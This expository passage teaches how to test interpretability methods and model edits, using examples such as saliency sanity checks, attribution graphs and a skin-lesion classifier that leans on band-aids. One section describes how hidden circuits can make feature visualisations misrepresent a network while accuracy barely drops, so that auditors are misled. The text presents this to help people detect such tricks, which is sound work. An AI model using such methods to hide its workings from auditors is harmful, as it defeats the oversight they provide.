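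3. **Intervene on random parts as a control.** Any large enough disturbance can change a diagnosis. She should therefore make changes of the same size to, say, 99 randomly chosen features that are active in the same photographs. If the band-aid feature is no different from the others, it has a 1 in 100 chance of producing the largest effect. She also needs to know whether her test can detect a real dependence. Like Liu and Chen, her developers can build a case with a known answer, such as a copy of the classifier that they have deliberately trained to rely on a colored sticker. If the test misses the sticker, failing to find an effect of band-aids means little.

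4. **Test both directions.** Turning the feature off in photographs with a band-aid tests necessity, and setting it to a typical value in photographs without one tests sufficiency. If only adding the feature has an effect, the network may have a backup, or the added value may have activated a dormant pathway. If only removing it does, the feature may need other parts to work, as h2 needs h1. She should also compare both results with photographs in which someone has painted a band-aid in or out. The network computes all of its own activations for these, so they avoid the problem of impossible internal combinations, provided that the painting looks realistic.

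5. **Use new inputs.** If she tried 50 features on 40 photographs and kept the one with the largest effect, some of that effect is probably luck. She should repeat the test on photographs that played no part in the choice. These should include other clinics, skin tones and kinds of lesion, because backups can differ from one input to the next and a side effect may appear only in certain contexts. If the effect holds for one clinic's photographs but not another's, she should limit her claim to the first clinic until she knows why.

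## Why a network diagram is not yet an explanation

A diagram of the XOR network has two circles for the inputs, two for the hidden units and one for the output, with six arrows between them. The network computes y = h1 − 2·h2. Changing the weight on h2 from −2 to −1 turns XOR into OR, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. Changing the two output weights to 0 and 1 gives AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1:

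| x1 | x2 | XOR: h1 − 2·h2 | OR: h1 − h2 | AND: h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three networks have the same circles and arrows. Each has only six arrows, so someone could write the weights beside them. That isn't possible for a classifier with millions of weights, so any readable picture of it leaves out nearly everything. Readers can still use such a picture to answer some questions, depending on what it keeps.

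### What each kind of picture shows

| Picture | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Layer chart | The order and type of the layers, sometimes their sizes | The weights, and so everything the network has learned |
| TensorBoard graph | The operations in the program and the arrays of numbers that pass between them | The values of the weights |
| Node-and-edge view (CNNVis) | Groups of similar units, examples of what activates them, and the connections between groups | Differences between units in the same group |
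| Feature image | An artificial image that strongly activates one unit | How the unit responds to ordinary photographs |
| Saliency map | The input regions with the highest attribution for one output | What the network does with those regions |
| Attribution graph | The features active on one input and their estimated effects on each other and on the output | Other inputs, and any computation the features don't capture |

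TensorBoard builds its graph from the program, so the graph reliably shows which operation feeds which. A developer can use it to find a layer she forgot to connect. But the program treats weights as data, so the XOR, OR and AND networks have the same graph.

Drawing every unit and connection soon becomes impractical, because two neighboring layers of 500 units each can have 250,000 connections between them. CNNVis, a tool for inspecting image classifiers, groups units that respond similarly, shows image patches that activate them, and bundles the connections. This reveals more than a layer chart, but grouping can hide an important unit. If nine units in a group respond to skin texture and one responds to band-aids, most of the patches may show only skin.

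### How researchers draw and read layer charts

Neural network diagrams have no common notation. *Structuralist analysis for neural network system diagrams* (2021) collected 40 diagrams from a sample of 114 conference papers. Of these, 82.5% were meant to show how the network functions, yet no two of the 40 used the same set of visual elements, and fewer than half labeled the layers. *Why scholars are diagramming neural network models* (2021) notes that diagrams are inconsistent even though the networks have precise mathematical definitions.

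Readers disagree about what network diagrams mean. For *How Researchers Use Diagrams in Communicating Neural Network Systems*, Marshall, Freitas and Jay (2020) interviewed 12 people who work with AI and showed them six published diagrams. Some diagrams showed a list of values as a short row of circles. Five interviewees thought the number of circles was arbitrary, and one of the five pointed out that the real number had to be much larger. Two took the number literally ("If you have four, it means you have four"). Three others were unsure or would have checked the text.

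The interviewees saw the diagrams without the papers, and some of the confusion would probably have disappeared if they could have checked the text. But three of the 12 said they look at a paper's diagram before reading any of the text, because they are short of time and want to know whether the paper is relevant. If they misread the diagram, they might never read the explanation.

### Heatmaps that survive random weights

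A saliency map is a heatmap of attributions over the input, like the Grad-CAM maps that exposed the sugar beet network's reliance on agar. If it explains a trained network, it should change when the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. First, they replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the labels, then compared their maps with those from networks trained on the true labels.

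These are the results for random weights:

| Method | How it scores a pixel or region | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the class score changes with the pixel | The map changes |
| Grad-CAM | How strongly the last convolutional layer's maps support the class there | The map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Like the gradient, but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back | The map hardly changes |
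| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the previous two | The map hardly changes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value | The map looks similar, but its signs change |

The last result is easy to reproduce by hand. Take four pixels and a class score that is simply their weighted sum, so that each pixel's gradient is its weight:

| Pixel value | Trained weight | Trained weight × value | Random weight | Random weight × value |
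|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.32 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

A black pixel has the value 0, so it scores 0 whatever its weight. Both maps therefore highlight the two middle pixels and mostly trace the object in the picture. If the colors show only the size of each score, the two networks look alike, even though the highlighted pixels are evidence for the class in one network and against it in the other.

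Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects and needs no training. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps that most resembled this output. People expect a classifier to use the object, so an outline of the object seems a plausible explanation whatever the network is doing.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the outcome of these tests depends on the task. If a picture contains only one object, a good map of a trained network and a meaningless map of a random one may both highlight it. The paper therefore put two objects in each picture, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed from those of a random network, so its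 earlier failure doesn't show that it is always useless. A method that passes the tests may still be wrong, because its maps can depend on the weights and misrepresent what they do.

The test with two objects suits the dermatologist's problem. Her developers could train one network to diagnose lesions and another to detect band-aids, using photographs in which band-aids are unrelated to the diagnosis. If a heatmap method gives similar maps for both networks, she can't use it to determine which kind of evidence her classifier relies on.

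### Feature images that show the wrong thing

To make a feature image, a program usually starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise one unit's activation. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built units whose feature images have nothing to do with how they respond to photographs. Their example combines a unit D that responds to donuts, a unit F that responds to feathers, and an added classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for artificial images. The wiring can take this form, where k is a large constant:

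B = ReLU(D − k·E)

C = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))

A = B + C

With k = 100 and some invented activations, the new unit A behaves as follows:

| Input | D | F | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Photograph of a donut | 6 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Artificial image during the search | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

When the input is a photograph, A responds to feathers but not to donuts. During the search for a feature image, only D affects A, so the search produces a donut.

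Geirhos and colleagues added such a circuit for every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier. All the feature images changed, but accuracy fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%, a difference of about 200 of the 50,000 test images. With a different method, they gave all 512 units in one layer of another classifier nearly identical feature images without changing its accuracy.

Nobody is likely to build such a circuit by accident, so this result matters most to outside auditors, who may have to inspect a model whose maker is hiding something. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an unaltered Inception-V1. They measured how similarly the network processed a class's feature image and photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 is the usual similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

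Through the first two thirds of the layers, the feature images scored close to 0. In those layers, the activation pattern for the "cat" image was about as unlike a cat photograph's as an airplane photograph's would be. Similarity rose in the last third. Some difference in early layers is harmless, since an artificial image can have odd colors and textures, but the mismatch extended to layers that are supposed to respond to parts of objects. The test covered only feature images for the last layer, so images for hidden units might score higher or lower.

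Feature images also have a mathematical limit. A feature image approximates the input with the highest activation, and we can infer little about the rest of a function from its highest point. Suppose one unit outputs x for any input x between 0 and 1, while another outputs 0 up to x = 0.95 and then rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1. Both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, but at x = 0.9 the first outputs 0.9 and the second 0. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks in general, knowing both extremes does not guarantee a better prediction than guessing the midpoint between them, though this is a worst-case result and many real units may be more predictable. They advise using feature images to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it, and looking at real examples as well.

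### Sensible features in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because the researchers had deliberately tested many places without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It recorded the activations of BERT, a language model, with completely random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews, and found several patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive.

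Chance explains those correlations. If someone tests 200 unrelated patterns at the usual 5% threshold, about ten will pass, and a standard correction for the number of tests removes most such findings. A small classifier trained on the random network's activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance, which is harder to dismiss. One likely reason is that a random network still turns different words into different activations, so "terrible" remains distinguishable from "wonderful". The activations do contain information about sentiment, but the network has learned nothing about sentiment and does not use that information.

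Sparse autoencoder features raise the same difficulty. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Another language model described each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge which words in other texts would activate the feature.

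For the largest model, the descriptions worked about as well with random weights as with trained ones, but for the smallest, the random versions scored lower. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model new random numbers each time a word appeared, so the same word was never represented the same way twice. The scores fell close to chance.

The control suggests that the sensible features come from the input words. The word "banana" normally enters a network as the same list of numbers each time, and random weights turn that list into another consistent list. An autoencoder can then find a feature for "banana", and that description will be accurate. In every layer of the random networks, features mostly responded to one or a few words, whereas features from trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a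 high score for the descriptions doesn't prove that autoencoders have found something of interest in a trained model, not that they find nothing.

A 2026 follow-up randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed either the features' directions or the weights that determine when features activate at random starting values. In a third version, the directions could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to where they started. These restricted autoencoders did almost as well as ordinary ones:

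| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | With a random part |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Matching features to descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding single features that match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a subject without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Every version in the comparison still learned a great deal, so the result is less damning than it looks. If the directions are fixed, training can still determine when each feature activates. Even under the limit of 0.8, a direction that starts at a right angle to the ideal one can turn until its cosine similarity with it is 0.6. The results show that an autoencoder can score highly without learning all its parts, but they don't show that random features are as good as learned ones.

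Korznikov and colleagues have stronger evidence from artificial activations, which they built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs rebuilt the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of their variation. Yet three designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all the most common ones. If band-aids appear in only a few of the dermatologist's photographs, a diagram made from an autoencoder's features could easily lack one for band-aids.

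### Over-trust in accurate charts

An accurate picture can also mislead. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use two tools to inspect models that predicted income from census data. One tool plotted generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input, so the plots show the model itself. The other, SHAP, scores how much each input contributed to a prediction.

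The researchers had planted several faults in the data. They changed the age of 10% of the people with high incomes to 38, the average, which made predicted income spike at that age. Only four participants noticed that something was wrong. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems in the study, but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

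In a survey of 197 other data scientists, about half saw charts with labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. They found the model less reasonable than people who saw the correct charts did, which suggests they looked at the content. But they were no more likely to voice suspicions and rated the model just as ready for use. About two thirds of both groups combined rated its readiness highly. At most 5.6% could accurately explain what the scores on any of the charts meant.

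The study used tabular data and no deep networks, and people in the survey couldn't explore the data, so its numbers may not apply to heatmaps or feature graphs. It does suggest that technical training only partly protects people from trusting a bad explanation. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, but experienced participants also approved charts with rearranged labels. The dermatologist has less of that experience, but she is more likely than a data scientist to notice that a highlighted region makes no medical sense.

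### What attribution graphs can and cannot do

Pictures are still one of the best ways to find out what to test, because they shorten the list of possible faults to check. Heatmaps led plant researchers to the agar, and displays of filter activity led DeepEyes users to filters that their network didn't need. Both groups then changed something and measured the result, so their conclusions did not rest on the pictures.

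The researchers who developed attribution graphs make intervention part of the method. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build a graph for one prompt in these steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. This relative of the sparse autoencoder uses features to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers.
2. Replace the MLP layers with these features to get a replacement model.
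3. For the chosen prompt, add "error nodes" that supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. Keep the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, as they were in the original model.
4. Calculate the strength of each arrow as the activation of the feature where it starts times the weight that connects it to its target.
5. Remove the nodes and arrows that matter least to the output.
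6. Change features in the original model and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

Applying the formula in step 4 to the XOR network shows what such a graph adds to a layer chart:

| Network and input | Arrow from h1 to y | Arrow from h2 to y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, (1, 1) | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| OR, (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| XOR, (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR, (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

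For the input (1, 1), the arrows show how the two networks differ, but for (0, 1) the graphs are identical and step 5 would remove h2 from both. A graph can therefore be entirely correct for one input and still omit the unit that matters most for another.

Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement model for a small, 18-layer language model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match would probably be better on easier ones. Removing the least important parts of a graph typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behavior that the graph explains by only 20%. The remaining graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the simplified diagrams in the paper merge similar features into single boxes.

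The error nodes guarantee that the graph's output matches the original exactly, however little the features reproduce. If a layer's output is 10 and the features reproduce 7, the error node supplies 3; if they reproduce only 1, it supplies 9. The graph therefore has to be tested with the interventions in step 6. Ameisen and colleagues describe their intervention results as generally consistent with the graphs in a qualitative sense, with some deviations. That is encouraging, but a reader can't tell from it how often a particular arrow will be wrong.

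The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues show what information moved between words but not why it moved, because they take attention patterns as given. In one example, the model had to complete the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and answered "DAG". The graph traces paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from there to the answer. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns to these graphs.

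Other researchers can now check such graphs themselves. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free version of the method for models with public weights, and described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. The software, *circuit-tracer*, computes a graph, displays it in a browser and lets the user set features to any value to see how the output changes. This makes it easier to treat an arrow in the graph as a hypothesis and test it in the same program.

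### Three questions to ask about a diagram

Suppose the developers show the dermatologist an attribution graph with a strong arrow from a band-aid feature to "benign". She should first ask what they left out. If the score for "benign" is 3 and the arrow contributes 2, the remaining 1 could be the sum of two larger contributions, 4 from error nodes and −3 from lesion features that the developers removed to make the graph readable. They should tell her how much error nodes and removed parts each contribute to the score, with positive and negative contributions listed separately. They should also tell her which photographs they tried before choosing this one.

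The graph must also predict something that could turn out to be false. It implies that turning off the feature will lower the score by about 2, which the developers can test with the procedure for causal claims. The most useful predictions are those that differ between two explanations, as XOR and OR differ on (1, 1). If the feature might respond to any pale rectangle, the developers should test it on a photograph with a paper label beside the lesion. A feature that responds only to band-aids should stay inactive.

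Finally, she should ask whether a random network would give a similar picture. The developers can apply the same method to several copies of the classifier, each with different random weights. If the arrow is no stronger in the trained classifier than in these copies, it is not evidence of anything the classifier learned. A random network may still have a feature that responds to band-aids, because band-aids look different from skin, so the developers should compare the strength of the arrow and not just check whether the feature exists.

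Comparison with a random network is a weak test, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests comparisons with networks that are only partly random or partly trained. For the dermatologist, a better comparison would be a classifier trained on the same photographs with the band-aids painted out. It would have learned about lesions but could not have learned the shortcut. If its graph has an equally strong arrow from band-aids to "benign", the original classifier's graph doesn't show that it learned the shortcut from its training photographs.

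## Judging whether a refinement worked

Suppose the developers edit the classifier so that it treats a band-aid as skin, then test it on 1,000 photographs that played no part in the edit. The edited classifier corrects 30 of the original's errors and makes 22 new ones, so its accuracy is 0.8 percentage points higher. The dermatologist has to decide whether her clinic should use it.

### Could chance explain the gain?

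On 948 of the photographs, both classifiers are right or both are wrong, so only the other 52 help to decide which is better. If the edit were useless, each of these 52 would be as likely to be a new error as a fix, like a coin toss. The difference between fixes and new errors would then be zero on average, with a standard deviation of √52, or about 7.2. Dividing the actual difference by this number gives

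z = (30 − 22) / √(30 + 22) = 8 / 7.2 = 1.1

This paired test is called McNemar's test. By convention, a difference is significant if z is above about 2 or below about -2. A useless edit that changed 52 answers would produce a difference of 8 or more about one time in three, so chance could easily explain this gain.

The edit may still be useful, and the test set may be too small to show it. With the same proportions of fixes and new errors, z would reach 2 at about 3,250 photographs. The calculation assumes the photographs are independent, so five pictures of one lesion should count as one case.

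Overall accuracy may also be the wrong measure, since the developers wanted to correct one particular fault. Suppose the 52 changed answers break down like this:

| Group | Photographs | Errors fixed | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, with band-aid | 50 | 14 | 1 |
| Malignant, no band-aid | 150 | 3 | 4 |
| Benign, with band-aid | 200 | 2 | 12 |
| Benign, no band-aid | 600 | 11 | 5 |

For malignant lesions with a band-aid, z is 13/√15, or about 3.4, which is very unlikely to occur by chance. The classifier does worse on benign lesions with a band-aid, as expected when it can no longer use the shortcut. In total, it misses 12 fewer cancers and raises 4 more false alarms. This is a large improvement if one missed cancer counts as much as ten false alarms, the weighting used earlier.

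However, the dermatologist can rely on that z of 3.4 only if she chose the group before she saw the results, because anyone who checks enough groups will find a large difference in one of them by chance.

### Why fast feedback produces false gains

The same problem arises when an expert tries many edits. Suppose she tries 20 useless ones, each of which changes 52 answers, and keeps the one that scores best on the 1,000 photographs. The best of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation here is 7.2 photographs, so she can expect an apparent gain of about 13.5 photographs, or 1.35 points, from a useless edit.

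| Useless edits tried | Expected apparent gain of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 0.84 points |
| 20 | 1.35 points |
| 100 | 1.81 points |

These figures treat the edits as independent. Similar edits tend to change the results on the same photographs, which makes the false gain smaller but doesn't remove it.

Fast feedback makes the error more likely because it allows more attempts. If each attempt takes a day of retraining, an expert can make five in a working week. With a slider, she can make 100 in an afternoon, probably without counting them. She also sees the score after each one, so she can build on whatever happened to raise it.

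Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, measured the effect with 25 people who had studied or built machine learning models. Each tried to improve a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. They saw 56 words, one at a time, and decided whether the classifier should use each word. The screen showed how well the classifier did on 100 development reviews with and without the word, and the program retrained it after every removal. The researchers kept the results on another 2,500 reviews hidden. These are the average F1 scores, a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1:

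| Reviews | Before the edits | After the edits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 development reviews, score visible | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| 2,500 test reviews, score hidden | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The drop on the test reviews was not significant (p = 0.23), so the experiment doesn't show that the edits did harm. But the improvement participants saw on their screens did not carry over to new reviews. They rated the importance of the on-screen score at only 2.0 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for their own knowledge of the words, although their choices did depend on the score to some extent. An expert can therefore fit her edits to a score she believes she is mostly ignoring.

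Wu and colleagues then simulated such editing 97,200 times, with different datasets, types of classifier and ways of deciding. On average, no way of deciding improved the test score. Edits helped slightly with 500 labeled examples and hurt slightly with 5,000. The classifiers were older types, not deep networks, and the edits concerned single words and phrases, so these effects may differ in size for other kinds of refinement.

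People can improve a model when they know something that a small dataset doesn't show. In *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017), a model predicted the star ratings of kitchen products from the words in their reviews. It had 824 possible keywords but only 500 reviews to learn from. The analysis covered 45 people, who each judged 70 of the keywords by how likely they were to be relevant. Their answers lowered the mean squared error on 4,649 unseen reviews from 1.835 to about 1.75.

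Some participants saw the model's estimate before answering. If the model shows 0.7 and a person answers 0.8, part of that answer repeats what the model has already learned from the training data. Using the full 0.8 as new evidence counts those data twice. Daee and colleagues remove the repetition by dividing the person's odds by the model's. In this example, the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the person and 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 for the model. Their ratio is 1.71, which corresponds to a probability of 0.63. This correction improved the predictions for all 22 people who had seen the model's estimates and lowered their average error from 1.744 to 1.705.

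### A procedure for accepting an edit

The following steps guard against these errors. They apply to a retrained network as well as to an edited one.

1. Write down the fault and the target before editing. The dermatologist might write that the classifier misses too many malignant lesions when a band-aid is visible, that the edit should halve these misses, and that overall accuracy may fall by at most one point. She should also list the groups she will check and how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm.

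2. Keep a test set that nobody consults while editing. The developers need separate photographs for training, for trying out edits and for the final decision. Someone outside the team can hold the last set and release the results once. If a bad result leads to another edit, those photographs have become development data, and the next decision needs new ones. A team that can't get more should at least count its attempts and demand stronger evidence. For 20 attempts, a standard correction raises the required z from about 2 to about 3.

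3. Compare the edited model with the original, with random edits of equal size and with a cheap alternative. If random changes of the same size to the same layer correct as many of the targeted errors, the content of the edit didn't matter. A cheap alternative is to lower the threshold at which the original classifier answers "malignant". This also reduces missed cancers, so the developers should choose a threshold that gives as many false alarms as the edited model and compare the cancers missed. For a language model, the cheap alternative is usually a written instruction.

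4. Check the groups of cases that matter and abilities that the edit should leave alone. Weight edits can alter the treatment of similar inputs, so these deserve the most attention. A small group needs its own minimum number of cases, because no change among ten patients is weak evidence that the edit is safe for them.

5. Repeat the whole process with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the examples. The paired test covers the luck of which patients are in the test set but not the luck of a training run, which was the weakness of ReVACNN's comparison. If the edit involves no randomness, the developers can repeat it with different example photographs. A clinic that will use one particular model can accept that model on its own results, but it needs the repeats before it relies on the method again.

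6. Keep a record that allows the team to undo the edit. It should include the old weights, the exact change, the reason for it, the person who approved it, the number of attempts and the test results. Subtracting one edit from a model that has since received others may not work, because the developers fitted the later edits with the earlier one in place. It is safer to go back to the version before the unwanted edit, reapply the later ones and test again.

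### Does control help people or only feel helpful?

Users' satisfaction can't replace these tests, because people may like having controls that do nothing. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't change as they expected, they often blamed themselves.

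*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment that Vaccaro co-authored, found a much weaker effect. In it, 762 people browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had no control, some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and some had a slider that looked the same but showed a random selection. The 2018 experiment had found that a sham slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. In the new one, the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points. Fewer than a third of the people who had a popularity slider, working or sham, used it. Using the sham slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%.

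Hsu and colleagues suggest one reason for the difference. The earlier feed showed only ten posts at a time, so moving even a sham slider let people see more posts, which is a real benefit. Anyone who tests a refinement tool against a sham version needs to check that the sham brings no such benefit.

Choice may also create less of an illusion of control than researchers have assumed. Across 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* found that having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted. Researchers therefore have to measure the size of a placebo effect for each tool.

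Expectations can affect how people rate a tool without affecting how well they perform with it. In *The Illusion of Performance*, Bosch, Welsch and colleagues (2024) misinformed participants about a display's refresh rate. The participants' performance stayed the same, but they still believed what they had been told. The paper also cites earlier studies in which people felt that they performed better and with less effort when using a supposedly supportive interface that did nothing.

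Working controls can have a similar effect. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), people used an AI agent for spreadsheets with and without a mode that let them inspect and control its plan. Participants almost never used the controls, and the results were similar with and without the mode, but they preferred having it and felt more in control.

The largest of these experiments is by Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. With help from a simple model, participants predicted whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release, whether a defendant would commit another crime, or what profession a person had, based on a short biography. Each of the three tasks had 1,296 participants. Some saw a fixed explanation that highlighted important features, while others could also change a defendant's details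 or delete words from a biography to see how the prediction changed.

People given interactive explanations were no more accurate than people given fixed ones, and no better at rejecting the model's wrong predictions. Those who could interact with the model during the task still found its help more useful in both tasks about defendants, but not in the one about professions. The interactive versions took 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the fixed ones.

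Interaction may even have drawn people's attention to a weaker predictor. In the task about release before trial, people who had used interactive explanations more often named age as one of their biggest influences, and less often named prior convictions, which predicted better. Participants were online workers rather than judges. They explored the model but nothing they did changed it, so the result is not evidence about the value of correcting a model. The study of 705 people who worked with concept models was slightly more encouraging, but its evidence that editing helped was fragile.

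### Sliders compared with prompts

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) tested whether people write better with controls that act on a language model's activations. For each writing task, the system generates 30 versions of a text and finds the directions in which the activations vary most. Another language model names these directions, for example "formality" or "urgency", and the user adjusts them with sliders.

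Sixteen people revised the same five texts with the sliders and with written prompts. Half of them started with each method.

| Measure | Prompts | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Mental demand (median, 1 to 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Effort (median, 1 to 7) | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration (median, 1 to 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success (median, 1 to 7) | 6 | 6 |
| Gave more control, according to | 7 people | 9 people |
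| Preferred for own writing by | 8 people | 8 people |

The drop in effort is consistent, since nobody rated the sliders as taking more effort than prompting. 15 of the 16 people also said the sliders suggested changes they would not have thought to ask for in a prompt. But people were less sure that each slider changed only what its label described.

These results don't show that the texts were better, because nobody rated them blind. The time saved was measured from logs rather than self-reports, but participants stopped when they were satisfied. They may have stopped sooner with the sliders because they reached their goal faster, or because they had fewer options, since the experiment didn't let them combine sliders with prompts. Ratings of success were equal, but with only 16 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

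Participants wrote down what they wanted to change before they saw the sliders, so a follow-up could test this fairly easily by having independent judges compare the two finished texts with that statement. It could also add a third group whose sliders have the same labels but steer in random directions. If that group also reported less effort and equal success, the benefit would not come from the directions that DimSteer found.

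### Mistakes and disagreements among experts

Some evidence suggests that medical staff can improve a model if they have enough control. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025), in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, asked 74 doctors, nurses and paramedics, some still in training, to improve a model that predicts diabetes. Half of them chose which measurements the model used and which ranges of values to keep in its training data. The other half could only accept or reject automatic corrections. After ten minutes, 84% of the first group had a model more accurate than the original, compared with 67% of the second.

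The difference between the groups is more convincing than the 84%. Participants could retrain the model as often as they liked to raise its accuracy, and the main text doesn't mention a test set withheld from them. If each attempt had an even chance of beating the original, someone who kept the best of three would beat it seven times out of eight. But the number of attempts did not differ significantly between the groups, so repeated attempts alone probably don't explain why manual control did better. A new test would also need to include the patients whose values participants had filtered out, because removing difficult cases can make a model look more accurate.

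Some participants made the model worse, and one said, "There is too much risk involved when dealing with medical data directly." Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore propose that other experts approve each change, that groups of experts decide together with AI specialists, and that the system record all changes so users can reverse them. They did not test these proposals.

A clinic could start by separating corrections to one case from changes to the shared model. Any doctor can overrule the model for her own patient, since this affects no other patient. Any doctor should be able to propose a change to the shared model, but a second specialist should review it without knowing the proposer's answer. Someone other than the proposer should run the acceptance test, and one named person then approves the change. Without such a rule, the most recent edit takes precedence and may undo a colleague's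 correction without either doctor noticing.

Voting reduces errors only if the experts make different ones. If three dermatologists are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same errors. Agreement doesn't prove that the experts are right. The machine learning practitioners in the study of film reviews weighed the evidence more consistently than a group of online workers, but their edits didn't improve the classifier.

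How to settle a conflict depends on what the experts disagree about. If one calls a lesion benign and another calls it malignant, a biopsy can often decide. If there is no biopsy, the developers can keep both labels. When two of three experts label a photograph malignant and training uses all three labels, the loss is lowest when the model gives malignancy a probability of 2/3. That is a reasonable output if the photograph is ambiguous, but not if one of the experts made a mistake.

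Experts may also disagree about which evidence is relevant. Suppose one dermatologist wants the classifier to ignore everything outside the lesion, while another objects that a mole is more suspicious if it looks unlike the patient's other moles. Both agree that band-aids are irrelevant, so the developers can immediately make the classifier ignore them. They can then train one version with the surrounding skin and one without it, and compare them on photographs that neither dermatologist has used to argue her case.

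The people responsible for the clinic's patients have to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer, because no test set can settle a disagreement about that. Ideally, they decide before they know which version of the classifier their choice favors. If two clinics have good reasons to choose differently, they can use the same weights with different thresholds.
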